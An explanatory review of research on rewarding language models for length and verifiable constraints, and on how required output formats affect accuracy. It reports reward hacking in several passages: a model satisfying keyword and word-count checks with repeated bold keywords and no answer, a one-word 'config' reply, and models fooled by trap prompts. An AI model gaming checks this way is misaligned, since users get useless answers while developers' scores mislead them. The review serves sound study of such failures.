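More recent work tries to shorten answers even when the prompt sets no limit. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained models on open-ended tasks such as writing and advice, using a second model to score the quality of each answer. Reinforcement learning of this kind often makes answers longer.

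A simple bonus for short answers can make training penalize better, longer ones. Here, training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt and less likely if it scores below. Suppose a long answer scores 0.72 and a short one 0.68, so the average is 0.70. A bonus of 0.10 raises the short answer to 0.78 and the average to 0.75. The long answer is now below average, so training makes it less likely despite its higher quality. Weng and colleagues' method, QGLAS, first identifies the answers of above-average quality. It then gives a bonus only to the shorter ones among those, and a smaller bonus when their quality scores differ widely.

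They tested Qwen3-4B on Arena-Hard, which also uses a model judge to compare answers with a baseline. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Training | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Mean tokens, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 16.5 | 3,792 |
| Quality reward only | 21.0 | 48.2 | 4,207 |
| QGLAS | 20.4 | 50.5 | 2,845 |
| GR³, an earlier length penalty | 17.1 | 45.5 | 2,824 |

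QGLAS cut output length by 32% compared with training for quality alone, with almost no change in the average score. A judge's bias toward long answers can't explain this result, because it would have lowered QGLAS's score. GR³ cut about as many tokens but lost more quality, so the loss depends on how the training rewards brevity as well as on how short the answers become. However, the token counts include the model's reasoning before its answer. Much of the reduction may have come from that reasoning, in which case the user would see answers of nearly the same length.

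The researchers also ran IFBench, a test of checkable constraints. A larger model, GLM-4.7-Flash, fell from 53.0 to 40.1 after training for quality alone and to 39.0 with QGLAS, although its scores for open-ended answers rose substantially. Most of the drop therefore occurred without any pressure to be brief. A developer who compared only the original and final models might wrongly blame the length control.

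Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, returned to lengths stated in the prompt, with targets from 10 to 4,000 words. Their reward depends only on the word count:

reward = max(0, 1 − |words − target| / target)

A 150-word answer to a request for 200 words earns 0.75. LARFT also shows the model answers it has written and trains it to state how many words each contains. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The writing quality scores come from tasks with a length target, while the GSM8K problems have none.

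| Training | Length score | Writing quality | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 62.9 | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| Length reward only | 67.4 | 58.9 | 74.2% | 73.4% |
| LARFT | 77.5 | 62.4 | 74.5% | 81.4% |

LARFT barely changed writing quality and recovered most of the loss on IFEval, but not the loss in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues' results show a drop of 8.0 points on GSM8K, although they put the largest drop on their knowledge, mathematics and science tests at 2.02 points and call the damage to general abilities negligible. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so an 8.0-point drop is about five standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance in which problems were chosen.

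The loss didn't appear in every model. Qwen2.5-7B went from 83.7% to 84.6% on the same problems after LARFT, while its length score rose from 53.8 to 80.6. How the length was stated also mattered, as Xiao and colleagues had found with RULER. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with RULER's special length tokens, its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.5% to 37.2%. Qwen2.5-7B lost only 2.6 points with the same method.

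## Rewarding only the constraint: a large measured loss

Two studies rewarded models for obeying many kinds of constraint, from required keywords to limits on repeated words. Both measured much larger losses of quality than Zhang and colleagues found with a reward for length alone. The first study measured its main loss on prompts without constraints, while the second measured its main loss on prompts that included them.

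### A reward that a program can give

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) call their method IF-RLVR (instruction following through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They took requests from a public training set and attached up to six constraints to each, leaving out contradictory combinations. A short Python function checks each constraint and returns 1 or 0. The reward for an answer is the weighted sum of these results, so with three equally weighted constraints, an answer that meets two earns two thirds of the maximum. Like the duration reward in *TiCo*, this sum does not depend on whether the answer deals with the request.

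The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes an answer more or less probable according to its advantage within a group of answers to the same prompt, 16 in this case:

advantage of an answer = its reward − average reward of the group

The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Olmo 3* (2025) drops that division because it gives too much weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard.

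Suppose the car assistant writes four replies about the orange engine lamp. One is helpful and one is evasive, but both last eight seconds and earn a reward of 1. The other two last twenty seconds and earn 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the helpful and evasive replies each have an advantage of +0.5, and training reinforces them equally. Over many prompts, training could reinforce evasive replies more often than helpful ones, because filler is easy to stretch or cut to the right length and so may earn the reward more often.

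### The loss on plain prompts

Leading models already scored above 80% on IFEval, which has only 25 kinds of constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained for those 25, so they wrote IFBench, a new test with 300 prompts and 58 other kinds of constraint, none of which they used in training. Their main experiment started from Tülu 3 8B DPO, a chat model already trained with supervised learning and DPO.

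| Test | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The AlpacaEval prompts are general requests with no added constraints, so the drop from 33.5 to 21.3 is a loss on tasks the training did not target. The model lost more than a third of its win rate, although Pyatkin and colleagues write that the training "slightly harms" tests such as this one. The drop is more than five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The DPO stage had raised the model's score from 12.4 to 33.5, and IF-RLVR undid more than half of that gain.

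A judge's preference for long answers probably doesn't explain the fall either. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the original model, gives the same score of 33.5 and identifies it as a length-controlled win rate.

A developer who checked only the knowledge and maths scores would have missed the large loss in answer quality. The fall on GSM8K could be due to chance, and the fall on MMLU is real but small. These tests mostly check whether a final answer is right, while in AlpacaEval a judge compares whole answers to everyday requests.

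A much lighter run from the same starting model caused no such loss. *Tulu 3*, which introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, describes training on about 30,000 prompts, half of them maths problems and half requests with constraints. The developers also subtracted a penalty from the reward as the model moved away from its starting point:

objective = verifier reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

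They then kept an early checkpoint. Its IFEval score rose by only 1.3 points, to 82.4, while AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5 to 34.5 and GSM8K from 84.3 to 87.6. Other runs reached 84.8 on IFEval, but those models tended to do worse on the other tests. This suggests that the loss depends on how hard the developer trains for the constraint, though the two projects also used different training data.

One of the published answers from a model trained with IF-RLVR shows how far things can go. The prompt asks how much a flower shop should cut its price to maximise profit. The shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and every yuan off the price sells 25 more. A cut of x yuan gives a daily profit of

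(40 − x) × (20 + 25x)

which peaks at 10,404 yuan when x is 19.6. The prompt also demands at least 972 words, five uses of "interview", six highlighted passages, and the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model's answer consists of those keywords in bold, repeated over and over: call, implement, physical, shoulder, interview, interview. That round has six words, so 162 repetitions make exactly 972 words and satisfy every demand. The answer contains no price and no profit.

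### A change in how answers begin

Some of the harm may come from a habit the model learns on constrained prompts and carries over to plain ones. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two pretrained Qwen models on constraints alone, then gave them competition maths problems with up to 32 attempts at each. As training went on, the share of problems solved at least once fell. The models had begun to answer immediately instead of working towards an answer, and "Answer" had become their most probable first word.

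The researchers then made the tuned models begin their answers as the original models would have. Both models solved more problems again, so at least part of the lost skill was still there. Tülu's GSM8K score may have held up better because Tülu was already a chat model with a settled way of answering, while Wei and colleagues started from models without that training. Wei and colleagues also trained each version only once.

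Constraint training doesn't always harm maths. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) replaced the programmatic checks with a language model that graded answers against a checklist for each prompt. The trained model gained 2.0 to 2.6 points on a set of 500 competition problems, although its training data contained no maths.

### Adding a reward for the answer

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to recover the lost answer quality by using a preference model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, alongside the verifier reward. They set the threshold for the preference model's score at 7, which was about the average.

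| Verifier reward | Preference score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| V above 0 | S above 7 | V + 1 |
| V above 0 | S of 7 or less | V − 0.5 |
| V of 0 | Any | V |

With a single constraint worth 1 point, a good answer that passes gets a reward of 2, a poor one that passes gets 0.5, and any answer that fails gets 0. The flower-shop string would lose much of its reward, but a useless answer that passes still gets more than an excellent one that fails.

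The AlpacaEval 2 score rose back to 31.6, recovering 10.3 of the 12.2 lost points, but constraint satisfaction fell. IFEval ended at 86.1, with a little under half of its original gain left, and IFBench ended at 30, with about a quarter left.

The preference reward may not explain all of that difference. Pyatkin and colleagues report the result after 1,100 training steps, but they describe about 2,000 as typical. In another experiment, they trained the same starting model on a different set of prompts with only the verifier reward, and it scored just 30.6 on IFBench. A fair test would train both versions on the same prompts for the same number of steps.

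Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, got a better result by rewarding more kinds of constraint. A program checked length, format and keywords, and a language model checked demands on style and content. The reward was the average of the two scores. Training Tülu 3 from its checkpoint before DPO raised its IFEval score from 68.4 to 84.5 and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0. This checkpoint had a lot of room to improve, since the researchers measured the finished Tülu 3 at 39.9 on AlpacaEval 2. With a second model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 16.6 to 15.5.

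When Peng and colleagues removed the language model from the reward and kept only the programmatic checks, the IFEval score reached 74.7. The score on CFBench, which tests a wider range of constraints, fell to 59, below the trained model's 63 before any of this training. They didn't report an AlpacaEval score for that version.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, had a language model confirm that each answer fulfilled the purpose of the request before the answer could receive any reward. They measured the benefit with trap prompts. One is a request for a blog title inside double angle brackets, with the word "title" in brackets as an example. A model that copies the example passes the scripted check without writing a title. When scripts alone supplied the reward, the share of traps the model fell for peaked at 65.7% during training. They report that adding the language model's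 check cut the rate from 14.53% to 7.60%.

With that check, Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score rose from 72.64% to 83.73%, and its average over 12 general tests barely changed (66.95 before, 67.18 after). The version without the check cheated more but scored higher on IFEval (90.0%), so a developer choosing by that score would have picked it.

### The loss on constrained prompts

Yoon and colleagues repeated IF-RLVR with five model configurations: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning before the answer, and Tülu 3 8B DPO. They trained on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each, tested on IFBench, and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate response quality from 1 to 10. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in all five configurations.

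The base policy may have scored well by ignoring some constraints, so Yoon and colleagues grouped the prompts by whether the answer passed the check before and after training. Quality fell by 2.05 points where only the tuned model passed, and still fell by 1.26 points where both passed.

One example prompt asks what a piece of Python code does and forbids using any word more than five times. The base policy explained the function in three sentences, passed the check and scored 7. The tuned model's whole answer was the word "config", which also passed but scored 1. Another prompt asks for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, as a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The base policy defined the terms but omitted the markers, while the tuned model used the markers but listed the four terms without definitions.

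Short answers are a safe way to pass many such checks. After training, Qwen3-1.7B's answers averaged 152 tokens, down from 485. Quality fell most on constraints about individual words, where the models had been weakest and constraint satisfaction rose most. Pyatkin and colleagues had also found a large gain on IFBench's word constraints, from 7.0 to 48.1.

### Released models

Yoon and colleagues also looked for the problem in models that other developers had trained. They compared three pairs of Olmo 3 checkpoints, which the developers had released from just before and just after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more of IFBench's constraints but gave worse answers to the requests.

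The constraint reward was only one part of that training. For the Olmo 3 Think models, about 30,000 of the 105,000 prompts had constraints, and the rest covered maths, code and general chat. The pairs therefore can't show which reward caused the fall.

The same training did no visible harm to answers on plain prompts. *Olmo 3* reports that the 7B Think model's IFBench score rose from 28.3 to 41.6, while its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 went from 50.6% to 52.1%, so a developer who tested it only on AlpacaEval would have found no loss. Plain answers probably held up because about 21,000 of the training prompts were ordinary chat requests, and a model judge scored the quality of the answers to them. That reward would have protected plain answers directly, while the constrained prompts still had only a programmatic check.

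Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the answers of current frontier models, and averaged the three judges' ratings. Models that satisfied more of IFBench's constraints tended to give worse answers. The models they tested both with and without the constraints all did well on the requests alone, but those that satisfied the most constraints lost the most quality when the constraints were added. DeepSeek V4 Pro's string of digits is an example of this loss.

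This pattern comes from a small group of models that differ in many ways, so it doesn't establish that verifier rewards caused the loss. It still makes IFBench scores hard to interpret. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, measures instruction following using only the constraint score from IFBench, so answering the question doesn't improve a model's position in its ranking.

### What the reward leaves out

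Yoon and colleagues explain the loss with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraint and y an answer. A model that follows instructions well should choose answers that are probable given both x and c:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Taking logarithms of the rest gives

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

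The verifier reward covers the first term, which depends on whether the answer meets the constraint. It omits the second, which is how plausible the answer is as a response to the request alone.

Suppose the helpful reply about the engine lamp has a log-probability of −30 given the driver's question, and eight seconds of unrelated words has one of −150. Both meet the time limit, so the first term is log 1 = 0 for each and the reward is the same. The second term is 120 higher for the helpful reply, but the reward leaves out this difference.

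When an answer either meets or breaks the constraint, p(c | y, x) is 1 or 0, and the rule reduces to the formula for a perfectly trained version of Schenke and Baumann's Model 2. That model learned from answers sampled from the base policy, so its training data reflected the second term, p(y | x). IF-RLVR starts from a model with this distribution, but its reward does nothing to preserve it.

Plausibility is still only a proxy for quality. Chat models often write evasive replies like the one about the lamp, so that reply could have a fairly high probability too. An error that the base policy makes regularly would also count as plausible.

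### Why rewarding likelihood directly failed

The obvious remedy is to add the missing term to the reward. Yoon and colleagues measured it with the frozen starting model, which they gave the request without the constraint. They averaged the log-probability over the tokens of the answer so that long answers would not score lower just for being long. Call this average ℓ. An answer that met at least one constraint then earned

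reward = verifier reward + 0.1 × exp(ℓ)

The table shows what happened to Qwen3-1.7B on IFBench, along with the other remedies they tried.

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average ℓ | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier reward only | 41.44% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
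| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF, no lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF, no upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Training with the verifier reward alone produced answers to which the starting model assigned very low probability. Their average log-probability per token was −5.91, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.3%, compared with 22% before training. The direct bonus raised likelihood well above its original level, but quality ended even lower than without the bonus.

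The tuned model had learned to repeat itself. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the next repetition is easy to predict, so it raises the average. Take a 50-token answer with an average of −1.5 and add 150 tokens of repetition at −0.05 each:

(50 × −1.5 + 150 × −0.05) / 200 = −0.41

The longer answer gets a bonus about three times as large but contains no more information. Of the two-token sequences in the trained model's answers, 17.7% were unique, down from 71.3% in the base policy's.

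Even such a small bonus can have this effect because GRPO compares answers within a group. The rise from −1.50 to −0.68 adds less than 0.03 points to the reward, while meeting all the constraints adds 1. But when every answer in a group meets them, the verifier rewards cancel out and the bonus alone determines which answers training reinforces. If Yoon and colleagues kept GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, it would also have magnified the tiny differences in the bonus.

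### CALIF: a range instead of a maximum

Yoon and colleagues then rewarded a range of likelihoods instead of ever higher likelihood. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraint and once without. The researchers score both answers against the plain request. The constrained answer's score, ℓ₀, sets the lower bound of the range, and the plain answer's score, ℓ₁, sets the upper. Their method, CALIF (calibrated likelihood for instruction following), divides answers into three regions.

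| Likelihood of the new answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | Verifier reward |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | Verifier reward, plus 0.1 if it is above 0 |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

An answer below the range gets no bonus because it is a less natural response to the request than the one the model gave before training. An answer above the range gets a reward of 0 because it is more predictable than the model's ordinary, unconstrained answer, and so may be repetitive. If ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, no answer gets the bonus, and any answer above ℓ₁ still gets a reward of 0.

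Suppose the bounds are −1.6 and −0.9 and three answers meet the constraint. The answer at −5 earns a reward of 1, the one at −1.2 earns 1.1, and the one at −0.4 earns 0. The one-word answer "config" could still earn the full verifier reward, but a proper explanation that also passed would normally earn more.

Across the five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64%, which is 43% of the gain from the verifier reward alone. Quality was 4.51 before training and 4.59 after. For Qwen3-1.7B, the table shows that removing the lower bound made quality fall as far as it had with no protection, while removing the upper bound made answers longer and lowered quality by about half a point.

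Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with a bonus from a model judge. For Tülu 3, training with a judge larger than the model produced slightly better answers than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.89% against 29.78%). The quality scores favour the judge because the researchers used the same grading prompt for training and testing. CALIF needs no judge and adds at most one pass of the starting model over each answer.

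### Why a stronger KL penalty didn't help

Yoon and colleagues tested a simpler safeguard than CALIF, a stronger KL penalty. Using the verifier reward on Qwen3-1.7B, they raised the penalty's weight, β, to as high as 0.05, fifty times their usual setting. At that weight, quality stayed at its original 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%. CALIF reached 28.78% with the same quality.

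This is probably because the penalty keeps the tuned model close to the base policy's answers to the constrained prompt, which break the constraint on nearly four prompts in five. The penalty therefore discourages changes that make an answer comply as well as changes that remove its content. CALIF instead compares the answer with the plain request, so the model can move away from its earlier noncompliant answers as long as the result still reads like a natural response.

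Other researchers found the same trade-off. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a weak penalty didn't prevent the model from falling for trap prompts. Wei and colleagues trained a model on maths and then on constraints, with four strengths of penalty. The strongest penalty largely preserved the model's maths score but improved its performance on constraints the least, and the weaker ones only delayed the decline in maths.

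### How much of the loss was the price of obeying?

Some constraints conflict with the task, so even a perfect model would lose quality by following them. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. They checked IFBench by hand to avoid prompts where a model could not satisfy both the request and the constraint, but their list still includes an instruction to repeat the request with its first word changed and not answer it. The training constraints include several similar copying tasks. A model is rewarded on these only if it copies the text instead of answering the question, which gets it a low score for quality.

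The judges made this problem worse, because both teams had them rate each answer against the request without its constraint. A summary whose words must begin with successive letters of the alphabet will look strange to a judge that isn't shown that rule. Some of the 2.05 points lost on newly passed prompts must therefore be an acceptable consequence of doing what the user asked.

That explanation works less well for the 1.26 points lost where the base policy had already passed, because the base policy's answers show that the model could have met those constraints with a better response. The better response's only disadvantage might be that it passes less reliably. An explanation that narrowly avoids using a word six times may fail on the next attempt, while a one-word answer passes every time. Even so, a reader would hardly accept "config" as an answer just because it passes more reliably.

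On the prompts where CALIF turned a failure into a pass, quality fell by only 0.28 points, so obeying those constraints did little harm to quality. But CALIF passed only 34.64% of prompts, compared with 44.93% for the verifier reward, and the prompts it failed may be those where obeying the constraint lowers quality more.

Neither study had people grade the answers, and a single judge produced most of Yoon and colleagues' ratings. That judge may also have given answers lower ratings just for being short. But several other results also suggest a loss of quality. Pyatkin and colleagues found the drop with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In side-by-side comparisons with the order of the answers swapped, GPT-5.6 Sol chose CALIF's answers over the verifier-trained model's 78.1% of the time, counting ties as half.

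ComplexBench, a separate test with specific scoring questions for each instruction, includes a category for whether an answer is useful and factually correct. Training with the verifier reward lowered that score in all five configurations, by 6.3 points on average and by 8.9 for Tülu 3. With CALIF, the score always stayed within one point of the original. An error in one judge's overall rating can't easily explain all of these results.

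The verifier-trained models did give more answers that were both correct and compliant. On maths problems with added constraints, Wei and colleagues found that training on constraints raised the share of such answers from 9.4% to 14.8%, because compliance rose from 25.0% to 43.1% while accuracy hardly changed. A user who can't use an answer in the wrong format would prefer the tuned model, although most of its compliant answers were still wrong.

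How much obeying a constraint lowers answer quality also depends on how a developer pairs constraints with requests. For IF-RLVR, Pyatkin and colleagues drew constraints from a list and attached them to existing requests, with no guarantee that a good answer could satisfy them. Peng and colleagues derived their constraints from existing answers, basing the style and content demands on what each answer already did and the length limits on its length. At least one reasonable answer therefore met the constraints in almost every case. Schenke and Baumann's length requests had the same property, which may partly explain why their training appeared to do so little harm.

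## Asking for a format without any training

A fine-tuned model may answer constrained prompts worse because of the constraint itself rather than the training, so a tester also needs to compare the untuned model's answers with and without the constraint. Several studies have made this comparison with output formats, most often JSON, which puts each piece of information in a labelled field so that software can read it. If the car assistant books a garage visit, for example, the booking program needs the date and the fault in separate fields.

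*Let Me Speak Freely?*, an early study by Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), found that requiring a specific format lowered the scores of models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo on reasoning problems. One of the losses, on a puzzle about joining the last letters of several words, occurred because GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before working through the problem. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed list, JSON mode sometimes raised scores.

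### Ten models and four formats

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten chat models with JSON, XML (fields between named tags), Markdown (headings marked by symbols) and LaTeX (the markup language of scientific papers). They define the cost of a format as

format tax = score in free text − score in the required format

The forms were short, with one field for the reasoning and then one for the answer. Three tests measured reasoning: 500 competition maths problems (MATH-500), 198 graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) and 500 logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The prompt always specified the format, and in some runs software also enforced it through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format.

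The table averages the three tests and all available formats. The first six models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them.

| Model | Free text | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
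| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| gpt-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

A correct answer counted even if the model broke the format. In maths, the scoring program often missed correct answers inside markup, and it would mark "10%" wrong when the stored answer was "10". Replacing the program with a model judge cut the average loss on MATH-500 from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss came from the scoring.

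### Comparing answers to the same question

Lee and colleagues checked these differences with McNemar's test, which compares two answers to each question. The test ignores questions where both answers are right or both are wrong. If the format makes no difference, each answer should be the correct one for about half of the remaining questions.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, reports a case small enough to work through. Of 133 competition maths problems, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 10 only in free text and 3 only in JSON. The probability that 13 fair tosses split at least this unevenly is

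p = 2 × (1 + 13 + 78 + 286) / 2¹³ = 0.092

The bracket is the number of ways to get zero, one, two or three heads, and the factor of 2 includes equally uneven splits in the other direction. The model's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, but p is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the fall could be due to chance.

Lee and colleagues ran the test on 144 combinations of open-weight model, reasoning test, format and enforcement. They found 76 significant differences, of which 72 were losses. If there were no real effect, chance would produce about seven significant results, roughly half of them losses. The comparisons aren't independent, because each set of free-text answers is the baseline for eight of them, but that is very unlikely to explain so many losses and so few gains. Of the losses, 40 were in maths, 26 in the puzzles and 6 in science. The science test has fewer questions, so it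 is less likely to detect a loss of the same size.

They also report a flip rate, the share of questions answered correctly in free text that the model gets wrong in the required format. It was 24.1% when the prompt only requested the format. Average accuracy fell much less, from 61.5% to 57.3%, because the model also answered some questions correctly only in the required format. Out of 100 questions, about 0.241 × 61.5 = 14.8 went from right to wrong. The net loss was 4.2, so about 10.6 must have gone from wrong to right.

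Random sampling probably caused many of those flips, rather than the format. The models answered each question once, with considerable randomness in their word choice, so two free-text answers to the same question would often differ too. A tester would need the flip rate between two free-text runs to know how many flips the format adds.

Flips were most common where the format changed the answer's length most, in either direction. Formatted answers were shorter in 71% of cases, and Lee and colleagues suggest that asking for a format compresses the model's reasoning. But difficulty could produce a similar pattern if hard problems lead both to answers that vary widely in length and to more mistakes.

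### Requesting a format and enforcing it

Lee and colleagues gave the open-weight models the same prompts with and without enforcement to separate the prompt's effect from the decoder's. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it, so the request accounts for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost. Of the 39 combinations with a significant effect, 36 already had one from the request alone. Enforcement lowered accuracy by a further 1.6 points but raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%.

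JSON lowered scores more in maths than it did on average. The six open-weight models lost a mean of 6.6 points on MATH-500 when the prompt requested JSON and 11.0 when software enforced it. For SmolLM3, the losses were 11.9 and 22.8 points.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) found an even greater difference between models on 200 school maths problems. Asking for JSON raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 4.2 points and gpt-oss-20b's by 5.7, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 3.4. Enforcing the format then lowered Qwen's accuracy by 1.2 points, gpt-oss's by 4.4, and Llama's from 80.5% to 55.2%. Lee and colleagues didn't test Llama, so both results can be right.

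Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Suppose the model has finished its reasoning and the correct answer fits the format. Then

P(correct, enforced) = P(correct, not enforced) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where Z₁ is the share of probability that the model gives to permitted tokens at the first step of the correct answer, Z₂ the share at the second, and so on. No share can exceed 1, so dividing by them can only raise the probability of the correct answer or leave it unchanged.

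The proof assumes that the reasoning stays the same. When the model reasons inside a JSON field, blocking tokens can also change the reasoning, and Lee and colleagues and Verma found losses in this case. Nguyen and colleagues report that enforcement matched or improved accuracy even there, with models that included Qwen3.5. But their enforced formats often restricted the answer too, for instance to exactly four letters on the last-letter puzzle, which gives the model a hint. Their results are therefore better evidence that a well-chosen restriction helps than that JSON syntax is harmless.

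Very small models, the kind a carmaker might run in a car, can become much less accurate when software enforces a format. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid JSON with or without enforcement, but enforcement cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Almost all the errors were wrong durations. For example, one request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute entry, which a calendar program would accept because the format was valid.

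### Writing in LaTeX

Lee and colleagues also gave models 500 writing tasks and asked for the results in LaTeX, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. Because the judge might dislike the markup, they also had it grade the prose with the markup removed. The table shows changes from the free-text score for four of the models. For the last column, the model wrote in free text first and then converted the text to LaTeX.

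| Model | Free text | LaTeX | LaTeX, markup stripped | Converted afterwards, markup stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56.7 | −6.8 | −7.8 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.5 | −13.7 | −10.1 | −2.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 32.4 | −6.8 | −5.6 | −4.2 |
| gpt-5-nano | 61.7 | −4.8 | −4.0 | −0.5 |

Stripping the markup removed about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's drop and made Qwen3-32B's slightly larger, so a judge's bias against markup can't explain most of the drop. A judge could still be biased toward longer texts, which stripping the markup wouldn't correct.

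### Answering first and formatting second

Writing first and converting afterwards also worked on the reasoning tests. The model answered in free text, with no format mentioned in the prompt, and then reformatted its answer in a second call. This significantly raised accuracy over answering directly in the format in 42 of 72 combinations and lowered it in 2. On maths, Qwen3-8B scored 8 points below free text when it answered directly in the format, but only 1 point below when it converted afterwards.

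On the science questions, the same model ended 7 points above its free-text score. Reformatting can't add scientific knowledge, so the second call probably helped in another way, such as by giving the model another chance to choose among the four options or to state its choice clearly. Some of the average recovery may come from this second attempt. The method also uses about twice as many tokens, and a driver would wait longer for the result.

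Letting a model reason in a hidden scratchpad before it writes the formatted answer helped about as often, with 43 significant gains, but it also caused 11 significant losses and didn't restore the writing scores. These results are harder to interpret because each response was limited to 8,192 tokens. With the scratchpad on, Olmo 3 7B's free-text score fell from 43.3% to 31.8% in science and from 69.3% to 51.7% on the puzzles. The model probably often reached the limit while still reasoning, which would make the free-text baseline too low and understate how much the format hurt its scores.

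### Closed models and an exception

Three of the four closed models (gpt-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) lost almost nothing when prompted to use a format, and on average they gained a little. The gain for gpt-5.4-nano came entirely from the logic puzzles, where the separate reasoning field seems to have made its reasoning more methodical. It lost about 1.4 points on maths and science.

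Enforcing the format changed the results for gpt-5.4-nano. With enforced JSON it scored 2.2 points above free text on MATH-500, but with enforced XML it fell by 59.4 points, from 88.9% to 29.5%. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and did no calculation. The older gpt-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and enforcement, so the task was feasible. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained the newer model on structured output mainly in JSON and the skill didn't carry over, but they can't check this because OpenAI doesn't publish the training data.

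### A long form and a short token limit

Fan's results seem to contradict the finding about Claude Haiku 4.5. On 100 of the hardest problems from the same maths collection, Haiku's accuracy fell by 36 points in JSON, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's didn't fall. Fan argues that the loss depends on spare capacity, because a model can handle the format on top of an easy task but not on top of one near its limit.

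The test conditions explain most of the difference. Fan's main 1,774-character JSON prompt required the model to restate the problem, rate its difficulty, list every known value with its unit and role, name possible pitfalls, check each step, describe another method and only then give the answer. Responses were limited to 2,048 tokens. As a control, Fan asked for the same content in ordinary prose.

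| Condition | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, free text | 89.3% | 88.7% | 62.3% |
| Same content in prose | 89.0% | 80.7% | 53.7% |
| Long JSON form | 88.7% | 52.5% | 34.3% |
| Long JSON form, 8,192 tokens | not tested | 84.0% | 36% |

Haiku hit the token limit on 49% of its JSON answers, and 45 of the 49 truncated answers were wrong. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens cut its loss from 36.2 points to 4.7, and it scored higher in JSON than in the prose control. Fan reports that no answer failed to parse, but the scoring program took the last number in any answer it couldn't read as JSON, so it would count a truncated answer as a mathematical mistake. On problems that both models solved in free text, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665.

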